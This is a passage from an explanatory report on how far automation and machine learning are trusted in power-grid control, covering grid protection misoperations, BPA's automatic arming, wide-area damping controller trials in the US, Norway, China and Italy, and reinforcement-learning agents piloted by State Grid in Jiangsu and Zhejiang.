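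Many of the misoperations counted in a rate of 4 or 5 per cent are unnecessary trips, which an N-1 grid can usually absorb, so the rate does not mean that protection fails in one emergency out of 20. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an 18-month record from one utility, with 79 misoperations among more than 1,400 operations. Unnecessary trips outnumbered failures to trip by about five to one.

The causes support the point about shared faults. WECC attributes 57 per cent of the 2024 misoperations to human error and 32 per cent to failed components. Incorrect settings alone caused 41 per cent, and these cases rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, even as the overall misoperation rate fell. Every misoperation that WECC attributed to settings, logic or design involved a microprocessor relay, but these relays are now so common that this is weak evidence of whether they are worse than older types. WECC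 suggests that unfamiliar configuration procedures and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed.

Most of these automatic actions therefore went wrong because of something a person had done earlier. Checking settings more carefully beforehand helps, and WECC recommends peer review, standard procedures for verifying settings, and checklists for putting new equipment into service. Requiring an operator's approval during the fault would not have helped, even if there had been time, because the operator would have seen the output of the same wrong setting.

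### Arming without an operator

At Jim Bridger, software updates the arming levels five times a second. On many other schemes, operators still do the arming. They look at the flow on a line, work out how much generation the grid would have to lose if the line failed, and select the generators that would be disconnected.

The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, long worked this way. *Grid Mod*, a 2020 BPA article, explains that BPA's operators set the arming by hand every hour, in large blocks and with conservative margins. Suppose a line needs 300 megawatts of generation armed at the start of an hour and 600 by the end. An operator who sets the arming once has to arm at least 600 megawatts for the whole hour. If the line fails in the first few minutes, the grid loses at least twice as much generation as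 necessary.

BPA first succeeded with automatic arming in 2017, on lines along the Interstate 5 corridor. Software applies rules to current conditions, such as the power on the lines and any planned outages, and chooses which generators would disconnect after each possible event. BPA wanted this partly because wind and solar output changes within the hour and partly because it was preparing to join a regional market that works in five-minute steps. BPA planned to extend automatic arming to the lines between the Northwest and California by June 2020, and to western Montana in 2021.

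Karl Knoll, who managed the programme, expected it to increase reliability by "reducing arming errors". This is plausible because an operator who sets many schemes every hour will sometimes choose the wrong generator or forget one. But while an operator's error is usually corrected at the next hourly update, a mistake in an arming rule recurs whenever the same conditions do and may go unnoticed until a line fails.

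## How did wide-area damping control move from trial to closed loop?

Wide-area damping control uses measurements from hundreds of kilometres away to counter slow power swings between distant regions for as long as they last, whereas a remedial action scheme acts after a defined event and then stops. American engineers first tried to damp such swings automatically in 1975, with a controller that damped one swing but worsened another. A redesigned version did well in tests on the real grid between 2016 and 2018 but apparently never entered routine service. A different controller entered routine service in Italy nearly eight years after its developers began simulations.

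### Power swings between regions

The generators on an interconnected grid all turn at the same average speed, but groups of them can swing against each other like heavy weights joined by springs. After a jolt such as the loss of a power station, generators in one region may run slightly fast while those in another run slightly slow. A moment later this reverses, and power surges back and forth along the lines between the regions. Engineers call this an inter-area oscillation.

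Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues (2019), in *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary*, list five such oscillations in western North America, with frequencies from about 0.2 to 0.8 Hz. A full swing therefore takes about one to five seconds, while the current itself completes 60 cycles a second. In the most troublesome oscillation, Alberta swings against British Columbia and the northern United States, which in turn swing against the southern states.

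The damping ratio, ζ, describes how quickly a swing dies down. After one full swing, the share of its size that remains is:

e^(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

After one cycle, a swing retains 73 per cent of its amplitude if the damping ratio is 5 per cent, and 39 per cent if the ratio is 15 per cent. At zero the swing continues indefinitely, and below zero it grows until relays start disconnecting equipment. Undamped oscillations helped break up the western grid in 1996 and were a factor in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

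Many large generators have a power system stabiliser, a local control that damps swings. Grid companies also keep the flow on long lines well below what the wires could carry, which wastes capacity. Better damping might postpone the need for new lines, which the Department of Energy (2017) said cost $1 million to $10 million a mile.

Control rooms have advisory tools for oscillations. In October 2013, BPA installed one that scans more than 100 signals and alerts dispatchers. BPA's procedures for responding to the alerts took effect in June 2016. A dispatcher can reduce the flow on a line but can't damp the oscillation by hand, because the corrective push has to reverse direction every second or two.

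Operators may also misread the problem. The Department of Energy (2019) describes a case at Boundary, a hydroelectric station in Washington State. Two nearby lines were out of service, and power began to oscillate as the station raised its output. The operators suspected automatic generation control, so they lowered the output and restarted the software. When they raised the output again, the oscillation came back.

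### Why a quarter of a second matters

A damping controller works like a shock absorber. When the northern generators are running faster than the southern ones, it sends extra power south, which slows the north and speeds up the south. Half a swing later, it does the opposite. These power adjustments have to follow the difference in speed closely, but it takes time to get measurements to the controller and commands to the equipment.

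Almas, Baudette and Vanfretti (2018), in *Utilizing synchrophasor-based supplementary damping control signals in conventional generator excitation systems*, convert the delay into an angle:

lag in degrees = 360 × frequency of the swing × delay in seconds

The cosine of this angle gives the share of the push that still opposes the swing. The Italian controller's average delay is about 250 milliseconds, which would have these effects if nothing corrected for it:

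| Frequency of the swing | Lag | Share of the push that damps the swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Hz | 27° | 89% |
| 0.8 Hz | 72° | 31% |
| 1.0 Hz | 90° | None |
| 1.2 Hz | 108° | −31% (the push feeds the swing) |
| 2.0 Hz | 180° | −100% |

At 0.3 Hz, the delay reduces the benefit by about a tenth. Above 1 Hz, the controller makes oscillations worse, so local controls have to handle them.

Engineers can shift the command forward to offset a known delay, but this is harder if the delay varies. *Measurement-Based Wide-Area Damping of Inter-Area Oscillations based on MIMO Identification* (2019) simulated a small two-area grid with an initial delay of 150 milliseconds. The controller's performance began to deteriorate with an extra 300 milliseconds, and longer delays made the grid unstable. With a total delay of 450 milliseconds, an uncorrected command reaches the 90-degree limit at only 0.56 Hz.

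### The Pacific DC Intertie

The Pacific DC Intertie is a direct-current line between northern Oregon and Los Angeles that can carry 3,220 megawatts. Electronic converters set how much power flows on it, whereas the physics of the network determines the flow on alternating-current lines. In tests, the line's power followed a changing command with an average delay of only 13 milliseconds, which makes the line well suited to damping.

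BPA tested the first damping controller on the line in 1975. It measured the power on a parallel alternating-current line nearby and adjusted the direct-current flow in response. This considerably improved the damping of the main north–south swing but worsened a faster one, in which British Columbia swings against the rest of the grid at about 0.6 Hz. The local measurement had introduced a right-half-plane zero, a property that makes some oscillation grow if the controller responds strongly enough. A weaker response would have been safer but less useful. According to *PDCI Damping Controller Summary of Project Achievements* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019), this problem and the lack of wide-area measurements were the main reasons BPA did not consider the controller for production.

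BPA returned to the idea in 2007 after several episodes of low damping, and researchers first worked out why the 1970s version had failed. By then the grid had phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that report voltage and current many times a second with time stamps from satellites. A controller could now compare the frequency in two distant places at the same instant. The new control rule, developed with Sandia National Laboratories and Montana Tech, was short:

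P = K × (northern frequency − southern frequency)

P is the power the controller adds to the line's scheduled southward flow, and K is how much it adds for each millihertz (a thousandth of a hertz) by which the north's frequency exceeds the south's. If K is 9 megawatts per millihertz and the difference is 10 millihertz, the controller sends an extra 90 megawatts south. At 14 millihertz it reaches its limit of 125 megawatts in either direction, about 4 per cent of the line's capacity.

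Comparing measurements from the two ends of the line would have given the best signal, but the project used PMUs at John Day and Malin, both in Oregon, to stay within BPA's territory.

Engineers had meanwhile been sending small test signals through the line since 2009. In nearly 100 such tests, they left the controller's loop open and checked that its command would have come at the right moment. *Design and Implementation of a Wide-Area Damping Controller*, an earlier paper by Schoenwald and colleagues, dates the first closed-loop test to 29 September 2016. The final project report also lists closed-loop runs on the previous day, the first with output limited to 35 megawatts.

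To create a swing, BPA used the Chief Joseph brake, a giant resistor in Washington State that draws 1,400 megawatts for half a second. Engineers fired it once with the controller on and once with it off, a few minutes apart:

| Date | K (MW per millihertz) | Damping, controller off | Damping, controller on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9 | 11.7% | 16.1% | 4.4 |
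| September 2016 | 12 | 12.7% | 17.8% | 5.1 |
| May 2017 | 9 | 13.1% | 14.4% | 1.3 |
| May 2017 | 12 | 13.3% | 16.1% | 2.8 |
| May 2018 | 9 | 9.8% | 15.8% | 6.0 |
| May 2018 | 15 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 5.9 |

Earlier publications give slightly different damping figures for the 2016 tests, such as 11.2 per cent with the controller off and 15.7 per cent with it on, but they show a similar improvement of about 4.5 percentage points. With that much damping, 12 per cent of the swing would remain after three cycles with the controller off and 5 per cent with it on.

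The improvement appears in all six pairs, so it is unlikely to be chance. Its size is much less certain. Stronger control action should add more damping, but the largest and smallest improvements both came with K at 9. The grid was already well damped on all these days, so the tests did not show how the controller would perform when damping was close to zero, which is when the grid would need it most.

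Based on the tests, Schoenwald and colleagues also recommend a controller gain, K, of 9 to 12 and advise against going above 14, because they expect the loop to become unstable at about 28. They found that the controller had little or no effect on the other inter-area swings. It could slightly amplify oscillations between 3 and 5 Hz, but these do not travel far through the grid.

### "Do no harm"

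The project's engineers built a supervisory layer around this simple rule. It checks the controller's inputs and outputs and switches the controller off if a check fails. Pierre, Elliott and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory System for a Wide Area Damping Controller*, describe three pieces of hardware that work at different speeds:

- The real-time controller checks the PMU data, their delays and the condition of the grid. It disarms immediately if it detects something abnormal.
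- A separate server works more slowly. Its job is to send small test signals through the line and estimate how close the loop is to instability.
- A watchdog circuit monitors a regular "heartbeat" signal from both computers. If either signal stops, or an operator presses the emergency button, the circuit opens a relay that disconnects the controller.

The layer also deals with bad sensors. The 2016 version used four PMUs in the north and four in the south, which gave 16 possible pairs. It calculated a command from every pair 60 times a second and used the best one available. When the controller switches off, its command fades to zero, because a sudden 125-megawatt change would itself disturb the grid.

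Missing data and a frozen computer are fairly easy to detect. It is harder to detect when a timely, correctly calculated control action is amplifying another oscillation, as happened in 1975. Only the slow server was meant to catch this, and it was still under development during the first closed-loop tests.

Switching the controller off is safe as long as the grid doesn't depend on it. The line keeps carrying its scheduled power, and the grid loses only the added damping. But the project also promised higher limits on the flow from north to south. If operators raised those limits because of the added damping, they would have to plan for the loss of the controller as a contingency. The Jim Bridger power station depends on its remedial action scheme in this way, and has to cut its output when the scheme is out of service.

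### Did it enter routine service?

The engineers next planned to run the controller unattended. They cancelled a first attempt in June 2017 to give BPA more time for simulations. The controller ran unattended from 24 May to 21 June 2018, limited to 25 megawatts in either direction instead of 125.

Several disturbances occurred in that time, including two partial failures of the direct-current line. The controller responded correctly to each and had no harmful side effects. The engineers compared one of the line failures with a similar one on 6 May, when the controller was disconnected, and found the improvement in damping "not especially dramatic". The lower limit made the trial safer but a large improvement unlikely.

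The Pacific DC Intertie damping controller probably never entered routine service, although BPA does not seem to have announced a decision against it. In October 2018, BPA (2018) was "considering commercialization". The final report in May 2019 still described permanent operation as a future possibility, and *Design of the Pacific DC Intertie Wide Area Damping Controller* (2019) called the controller a "proof-of-concept". The Department of Energy listed it as a research project in October 2019. BPA's *System News & Studies* page has closed-loop test plans for 2016 and 2018 but none for later years.

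BPA was willing to use PMUs for automatic control. In April 2017 it put into service a scheme that uses PMU data from several substations to detect whether voltage is becoming unstable, then switches equipment at several substations to correct it. The whole process takes less than half a second. WECC had approved the scheme as a safety net. The damping controller may have been harder to approve because it would have adjusted a major line almost continuously, whereas the voltage scheme switches equipment only occasionally. Tests of the damping controller also required coordination with WECC and the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power.

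### Norway and southern China

Norway's grid operator, Statnett, had tested a wide-area damping controller in November 2011, so it is doubtful that the American controller was the first large one "ever constructed and operated in the world", as the project summary claims. Uhlen, Vanfretti and colleagues (2012), in *Wide-Area Power Oscillation Damper Implementation and Testing in the Norwegian Transmission Network*, describe how the Norwegian controller adjusted a static var compensator, a device that raises or lowers voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power. The compensator stood at Hasle, on the main route for exports to Sweden, and already had a damping controller that used the flow on an adjacent line. The new controller used the difference in voltage angle between two distant substations, one in the south of Norway and one further north.

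The engineers disconnected and reconnected a 420-kilovolt line three times, once with no damping control, once with the local controller and once with the wide-area controller. The wide-area controller improved damping compared with no control. Its measurements usually arrived within 30 milliseconds, though a few took up to 300. For the 0.48 Hz swing the controller was meant to damp, a 300-millisecond delay causes a lag of 52 degrees, still within the limit. If communication failed for long, the compensator would switch back to local control automatically.

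The local controller reacted sooner after the line was switched, because the flow beside it changed at once. The angles measured at distant sites changed more smoothly and showed the swing between regions more clearly. Uhlen and colleagues concluded that they had too few tests to decide which was better. A company that already has a working local controller needs a good reason to replace it with one that depends on distant sensors and a communications network.

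China Southern Grid, which runs the grid in five southern provinces, went further in one respect, because its controller adjusted two direct-current links at once. According to Almas and colleagues, the controller's closed-loop field test succeeded, but the company then kept it in an open-loop trial to study its effect on the grid. Their account may have been out of date when it appeared, because it also describes the BPA controller as still in open-loop laboratory tests more than a year after that controller first operated on the real line.

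The caution is understandable because a successful field test covers only one day's conditions, and the strength and timing of a grid's swings change with the flows on its lines and the generators in service. Almas and colleagues also warn that a wide-area controller can interfere with the stabilisers already installed on generators.

An open-loop trial lets engineers compare months of commands with real disturbances at no risk to the grid. But because the commands never reach the equipment, a company eventually has to close the loop to learn whether they would shrink a power swing or cause another control to react badly.

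### Italy closes the loop

Terna, Italy's transmission operator, faced a growing problem with oscillations in which the northern and southern parts of the European grid swing against each other at about 0.25 to 0.30 Hz. The swings in frequency are largest at the edges of the grid. The grid also loses stabilisers as conventional power stations close. On 3 December 2017, two generator disconnections set off a 0.29 Hz oscillation that lasted more than ten minutes.

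*Field Deployment and Demonstration of an Adaptive Wide-Area Oscillation Damping Controller* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller that the Electric Power Research Institute and the University of Tennessee developed with Terna. It measures frequency in southern Italy and adjusts the voltage setting of synchronous condensers there. Changing the voltage slightly alters how much power customers' equipment draws, and the controller uses this effect to damp oscillations.

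| Start | Stage | Share of total effort |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Simulation, including a replay of the December 2017 oscillation | About 10% |
| September 2019 | Hardware-in-the-loop tests | About 40% |
| April 2022 | Field tests, first with one condenser and from June 2023 with a second | About 20% |
| March 2024 | Trial closed-loop operation and adoption in daily work | About 30% |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller operates a simulated grid through real sensors and communications equipment. Such testing revealed random delays, lost data and clock errors that had not mattered in pure simulation. In *Practical Wide-Area Measurement-based Power Oscillation Damping Tool with Adaptability*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues report later such tests with delays of up to 400 milliseconds, random loss of 5 per cent of the data and a 100-second gap. The controller damped the oscillation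 every time, though the tests all used the same disturbance, the loss of two generators.

Engineers ran the field tests in small steps. They checked the communications, measured the delay, and found out what a condenser would do if commands stopped arriving. They tuned the controller with the loop open before closing it. In a long open-loop trial, they bypassed the check that normally keeps the controller inactive, so they could compare a continuous stream of its commands with the measured frequency. At one point, a server's clock was wrong, and messages seemed to arrive before the sensors had sent them. The developers now recommend correcting the clock every four seconds.

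In normal service the controller is on standby most of the time. It acts only when two conditions hold:

- The frequency has swung by more than a set amount in several successive time windows.
- A separate program, which runs about every 25 seconds, finds that the strongest oscillation is the one the controller is designed to damp.

In the laboratory, the first check took about four seconds, or roughly one full swing, to detect a 0.27 Hz oscillation. The American controller did not have this delay because it responded to almost any difference in frequency. Terna's version is somewhat slower but has far fewer chances to do harm. It also does not respond to oscillations outside its set frequency range. With the laboratory setting of 0.24 to 0.31 Hz, it would stay on standby during a 0.6 Hz swing, however large the swing grew.

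The hardest field test was the sudden loss of about 300 megawatts of demand in southern Italy. Zhu and colleagues report that the controller improved the damping of both main European swings, so the higher figures in their results must be those with the control on:

| Swing | Controller off | Controller on |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.20 Hz | 12.2% | 19.4% |
| About 0.26 to 0.29 Hz | 11.7% and 13.1% | 17.0% and 20.5% |

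The improvement is larger than in most of the American tests, but the comparison is weaker. The engineers estimated the lower figures from the grid's ordinary fluctuations at other times, when its natural damping may have been different. They did not repeat the 300-megawatt disturbance with the controller off.

Terna was using the controller in routine operation by April 2025, and it was still in routine automatic use in 2026. Wang and colleagues report more than a year of reliable operation. Recordings from five real disturbances in January 2025 show the controller correctly sending commands at the same frequency as the oscillation, but nobody can tell how those oscillations would have developed without it. These accounts come from the controller's developers and Terna, and no independent evaluation seems to exist.

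Terna benefited from having new condensers, because the team could test the controller while the manufacturer was still on site to help connect it. The team also treated adoption as a separate stage of work. Getting from the first field test to a closed-loop trial in daily operation took almost two years, and that last stage took more effort than the field tests.

### A controller that updates its own model

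Engineers usually tune a damping controller using a computer model of the grid, which may be wrong or out of date. The Italian controller can instead estimate the grid's response from measurements. When no oscillation is present, it sends a series of small pulses through a condenser, changing the voltage setting by up to 4 per cent, and records how the frequency responds. It then fits a mathematical model to these measurements and uses the model to update the strength and timing of its damping signal. If an oscillation begins, the controller stops the pulses immediately.

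Wang and colleagues tested this in the laboratory on two swings. The controller raised the damping of the 0.62 Hz swing from 2.0 to 10.3 per cent, and of the 0.49 Hz swing from 3.3 to 13.1 per cent. It selected very different settings for the two and even reversed the direction of its push, so fixed settings that damp one swing could amplify another.

Like a learned model's, this feature's behaviour depends partly on data, but engineers chose the form of the model and it adjusts only a few settings. Terna's early experience is only weak evidence that such updates are safe, because the developers added the feature in February 2025 and two months later still listed field tests of it as future work.

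Other grid operators have mostly kept to advisory tools. In France, RTE has a system that tracks poorly damped oscillations and alerts its operators, according to *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), prepared for CIGRE's August 2026 meeting. One of the report's discussion questions was what validation, robustness and training wide-area controls would need before they could move "from advisory support to automatic remedial action". Giorgio Giannuzzi of Terna, who had worked on the Italian controller, was one of the two people responsible for that part of the report.

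## How much authority does machine learning have in grid control today?

Most machine learning at grid companies produces information for people to read, such as forecasts and warnings. However, some learned forecasts feed dispatch software that changes the output of power stations without waiting for approval. In China, regional companies of State Grid, the state-owned firm that runs most of the country's network, have also tried learned models that choose the control action. One of these models reportedly stopped hydroelectric units and reconfigured lines in June 2026.

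How widely companies use a tool is a poor guide to its authority. In the survey behind NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning, which had 47 responses, load forecasting was often in production, while work on switching orders had not gone beyond testing. A switching order lists the steps for opening and closing breakers and switches, for example to make a line safe for a repair crew. A draft order has no effect on the grid until a person carries it out, whereas a load forecast can help to change the output of dozens of power stations within minutes. The survey results therefore don't show that companies simply keep learned models away from dangerous jobs.

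### Advice to operators and planners

ERCOT's August 2025 paper on machine learning describes two learned forecasts already in use. One predicts how much energy the batteries in Texas will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both cover the period from two hours to a week ahead and are updated every hour. The main forecast is the average of seven models, and a separate neural network produces another forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. ERCOT's staff see the results in a web tool they use to investigate market problems. The forecasts are strictly advisory, because nothing happens on the grid unless someone acts on them.

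PJM has a tool that is further from the control room. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, describes HyperQ, which PJM deployed with Google's Tapestry project. It reads applications from developers who want to connect new power stations and flags possible gaps, such as weak proof that the developer controls the site, which PJM's staff can then follow up. A mistake might delay a project or waste staff time, but it can't overload a line.

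For the control room itself, companies and researchers mostly discuss alarm triage, outage planning, contingency screening and language-model assistants. There is less evidence that operators rely on these every day. A CIGRE working group, which finished a guide for system operators in mid-2024, presented machine learning as a way to help operators handle excess data and mental load. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, lists outage planning among the things AI tools can do, without saying that PJM uses them for it. ERCOT says one of its security calculations is so slow that it has to limit what it studies in real time, and suggests a learned model might speed up the calculation.

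Contingency screening and alarm triage are advisory, but they also determine what an operator sees. Suppose a grid has 10,000 possible contingencies and the software has time to study 500 of them in full. If a learned model picks the 500, the operator still decides what to do about each result, but nobody looks at the other 9,500. A filter that hid the wrong alarm would leave operators as unaware as FirstEnergy's were in 2003.

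Some of the advice that language models could give would be much harder to check than the rest. ERCOT suggests that employees might ask a model about operating guidelines or maintenance schedules. It also suggests that a model could interpret the state of the grid in an emergency and recommend actions such as load shedding. ERCOT lists both as potential uses, not as tools it has deployed. An employee can check an answer about maintenance by looking up the schedule. An operator with a minute to decide whether to disconnect a city district has much less chance to check the model's recommendation.

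Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the U.S. Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Supporting operators is an advisory role, but managing operations could involve almost any level of authority in the table.

### What grid operators say they want

PJM has been the most explicit about keeping operators in control. After hosting a summit on AI in October 2026, Khan wrote that PJM was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion was "more important than ever". He wrote that better tools should give operators and planners more time and the right data for their decisions. The mood at the event was not especially cautious. Le Xie, a PJM board member who co-founded a Harvard initiative on power and AI, called for "responsible optimism" in his keynote.

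Khan presumably meant that PJM does not plan to hand an AI system the decisions its dispatchers now make. He can't have meant that people approve everything, since automatic generation control (AGC) already acts without approval. This is one executive's statement of current intent, which could change, but it is consistent with how PJM has kept a person in its five-minute dispatch.

ERCOT's wording allows for more automation. Its paper says that "AI-driven automation" could reduce manual errors and improve real-time control, which goes beyond advice. But it describes language models as supportive tools that need expert oversight. The word "automation" may also be less sensitive in Texas than at PJM, since dispatch in Texas is already automatic.

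European operators are willing to help researchers study learned controllers, though this does not commit them to using one. Staff from the French operator RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and National Grid ESO, now NESO, co-wrote *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score. *RL2Grid* includes safety constraints and rules of thumb based on operators' experience, and concludes that existing methods struggle with the hard physical limits of real grids.

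### Forecasts that change base points

PJM's software solves for several versions of a load forecast, and a dispatcher chooses which solution to use. By 2021 the forecast came from a neural network. Suppose the network predicts a demand of 90,000 megawatts and the software also solves for 200 and 400 megawatts above and below that. A dispatcher who sees demand running ahead of the forecast might choose the solution for 90,400 megawatts. If demand then reaches 91,000, the plants are 600 megawatts short, and AGC has to cover the gap until a later run of the software. The dispatcher can also enter a larger adjustment to the forecast and solve again.

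A person at PJM therefore reviews the forecast before it changes a power station's output, but only judges whether the number looks right. Nobody checks how the neural network produced it, and doing so would be of little use because a dispatcher can compare the forecast with actual demand a few minutes later.

Dispatch in Texas and California does not wait for approval, so any learned forecast that feeds it can change what power stations produce before anyone has reviewed the forecast. Such a forecast is more than advisory, even if its builders consider it only a prediction. It is less clear how much of the demand figure in those two states comes from learned models. ERCOT's forecasts of batteries and large customers go to its staff, so they do not feed dispatch directly. California's operators often raise the demand figure by hand, but without that correction the software would use the forecast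 unchanged.

Wind and solar forecasts can enter dispatch another way. At MISO, the forecast that a wind farm submits limits how much output the software can schedule from it. Suppose a learned model forecasts 80 megawatts for a farm that can produce only 60. The software then schedules the full 80 from the farm and 20 megawatts too little from other plants. Even if an operator reviews the result, they could easily miss a 20-megawatt error at one farm.

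A learned forecast has much less authority than a learned controller would. It supplies one number, and an optimisation that engineers can inspect uses it to set each plant's output. The software still applies limits on each plant's output and how fast it can change. It also checks the flows on the lines, though the calculated flows will be wrong too if the forecast error is large or concentrated in one place. AGC corrects the resulting imbalance within minutes, and the next run starts from new measurements. These safeguards help explain why companies let forecasts into dispatch without treating them as machine control.

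The safeguards work less well against small errors that persist. ERCOT found that most price anomalies in its real-time market came from faulty input data for its dispatch software. It has been checking for them with fixed rules, which is slow and misses some errors, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. An error that recurred in every five-minute run for six months would affect more than 50,000 solutions. ERCOT does not attribute these errors to learned forecasts. It is developing a machine learning tool to find them by comparing the inputs with the prices. The tool would advise the team that validates market results, and may eventually help them catch errors made by other learned models.

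### Voltage control in eastern China

A learned controller selects the action itself. In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe one they installed in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in November 2019. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) extends the method to a whole province. The newest case is a dispatch system in Xinchang County, Zhejiang, which the state news agency Xinhua covered in *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026).

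| | Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu | A province in East China | Xinchang, Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage level | 220 kV and above | 220 kV and above | 35 kV and 10 kV lines |
| Actions | Voltage settings at five power stations | Voltage settings; output of 150 generators | Stopping hydro units; changing how lines operate |
| Who approves | Unclear | Software checks each action; a person's role is unclear | Unclear |
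| Main result | Fixed 1,014 of 1,019 cases of bad voltage | Fixed every violation in the test cases | Ended a reverse power flow on 12 June 2026 |
| Who reported it | Developers and the utility | University and State Grid researchers | Xinhua |

Voltage control was automatic long before these projects. In France, Italy and China, regulators on each generator correct its voltage within seconds, a regional control adjusts key substations over minutes, and a third level updates the targets every 15 minutes to several hours. A learned model that took over the upper levels would mostly replace an equation-based calculation, which is a smaller step than giving it a job that people do now.

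The Jiangsu model, which engineers call an agent, covers the transmission grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations and about 100 lines. Every five minutes it receives voltages and power flows from the energy management system (EMS). It then proposes a voltage setting for each of the five power stations, and a standard power-flow program calculates the effect. In training, the agent learns from a score:

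- If a voltage or line flow is still outside its limits, the score is negative and gets worse with the size of the violation.
- If everything is within limits and the lines lose less power as heat, the score is 50 plus 10 points for each percentage point saved.
- If losses rise by 2 per cent or more, the score is −100. A smaller rise, or no change, costs one or two points.

The average saving in the results was 3.6 per cent, which would score about 86. A saving of 0.1 per cent scores 51, and leaving the settings alone scores −1. The rule therefore encourages the agent to change something every five minutes, even if the saving is tiny.

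In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent that controlled voltage by adjusting 17 transformers. Without a bonus for leaving equipment unchanged, the agent adjusted all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. It made fewer adjustments when the researchers added one.

The Jiangsu results are best read as an open-loop trial, in which the agent's commands did not reach the power stations. Diao and colleagues write that the agent adjusts the generators' settings every five minutes, but they describe their evidence as numerical simulations on snapshots of the real grid. They also mention a separate pilot, then under way, that would use learned commands "in a closed-loop form" to switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. They probably would not have singled out that pilot if the first system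 was already closed-loop. It is unclear whether the pilot succeeded.

The agent gave valid instructions for 99.41 per cent of 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. At one snapshot every five minutes, the remaining 0.59 per cent would mean nearly two failures a day. The snapshots also cover only about 60 per cent of the five-minute intervals in that period, and a controller running real equipment would need a way to operate during the intervals without one.

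The test data may also have overlapped with the training data. The developers made two extra copies of their data, shuffled them and set aside a fifth for testing. If they shuffled all three copies together, a test snapshot had about a 96 per cent chance of also being in the training set. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the agent could handle six weeks of one winter than that it could cope with new conditions.

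Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, used a cleaner test on Jiangsu data from early 2020, with 1,000 snapshots that they kept out of training. They compared three ways of choosing the power stations' voltage settings:

| Method | Cases left unsolved | Average attempts when it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, tried repeatedly | 13 | About 12 |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | 22 | 1 |
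| Network trained to copy successful settings | 21 | 1 |

Random guessing solved slightly more cases than either trained model, because it had up to 1,000 attempts at each. Some cases probably had no solution, since voltage settings at power stations can't fix every problem. The trained models usually found an answer at once. That advantage matters if each attempt changes real equipment, but much less if software can try the settings in a simulation first.

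Speed is also a weak argument for giving these agents authority. The Jiangsu agent chooses its settings in less than 20 milliseconds, but it receives new data only every five minutes. An operator would have time to approve five numbers in that interval, and dispatchers at PJM approve a far larger set.

The provincial project added control of line flows. In one test on data from January to July 2020, the agent kept five important transmission routes below 90 per cent of their limits by adjusting generators' output by up to 5 per cent. Its developers ran these tests in the provincial control centre, with the existing automatic voltage control and AGC already in effect. Their design runs a power-flow calculation on each proposed action before a person or an automatic system carries it out.

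The power-flow check is a sensible precaution, but it needs an accurate real-time model of the grid. This undercuts one of the project's selling points, the developers' argument that a trained agent can act without such a model. The check may pass a harmful action if the model is wrong. If the model is accurate, a conventional optimisation could use it too, though perhaps more slowly.

Di Shi worked on both the Jiangsu agent and the 2024 study, which he wrote with engineers from ISO New England, the grid operator for six north-eastern states. They tested learned voltage control only in simulation, on the operator's own network model, and called practical deployment of the technique "nascent". Shi's use of that word more than four years after the Jiangsu installation suggests that learned voltage control had not yet become routine.

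### The Xinchang dispatch pilot

The Xinchang system is the strongest reported case of a learned model acting on a real grid. On 12 June 2026, solar output in the county rose sharply in hot weather, and power began to flow backwards, from the local network towards the higher-voltage grid that normally supplies it. According to Xinhua, an AI dispatch agent trained with reinforcement learning responded instantly by issuing commands to stop hydroelectric units and automatically changing the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended the reverse flow.

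Changing a line's operating mode normally involves opening or closing switches. If the agent did this without approval, it went well beyond the testing stage that NERC's respondents had reached with switching orders two years earlier. The report does not mention whether a dispatcher approved the actions or could have stopped them, though the word "automatically" makes human approval of the line changes less likely. A "command" to a hydroelectric plant may go straight to the turbine's controls or appear on a screen for the plant's staff to carry out.

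Xinhua also reports that local consumption of renewable energy rose by about 32 per cent from a year earlier, and that solar forecasts in the area reached an accuracy of 97.2 per cent. Neither figure measures how well the agent controls the grid. Consumption could have risen because the county had more solar panels or better weather, and the agent could make poor decisions even with accurate forecasts. The article gives no count of the agent's actions, its mistakes or human interventions.

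The risk is smaller than on the main transmission grid. A wrong action on a 10-kilovolt line may cut off some villages or a factory, while a wrong setting at 220 kilovolts could affect a whole city. Hydroelectric units are also easy to stop and restart, so operators could quickly reverse part of a bad decision.

News reports can make it hard to tell a learned controller from a planning tool. Xinhua also described a trial of nearly two months in Nantong, another city in Jiangsu, as using AI algorithms to adjust load. The trial aimed to spread customers' demand more evenly across the three phases of low-voltage circuits. The algorithms seem to have identified areas with large fluctuations, where the company then installed automatic devices. If so, people used the model's output to decide where to put the equipment, and the devices adjusted the load.

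By contrast, Xinhua attributes the commands in Xinchang to the agent itself. State Grid's Zhejiang company plans to use the system in more of the province.

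## Why do operators want a person to approve what a model suggests?

Whatever happened in Xinchang, American and European grid companies generally want a person to approve what a learned model suggests before it reaches equipment. They and the researchers who work with them give three main reasons:

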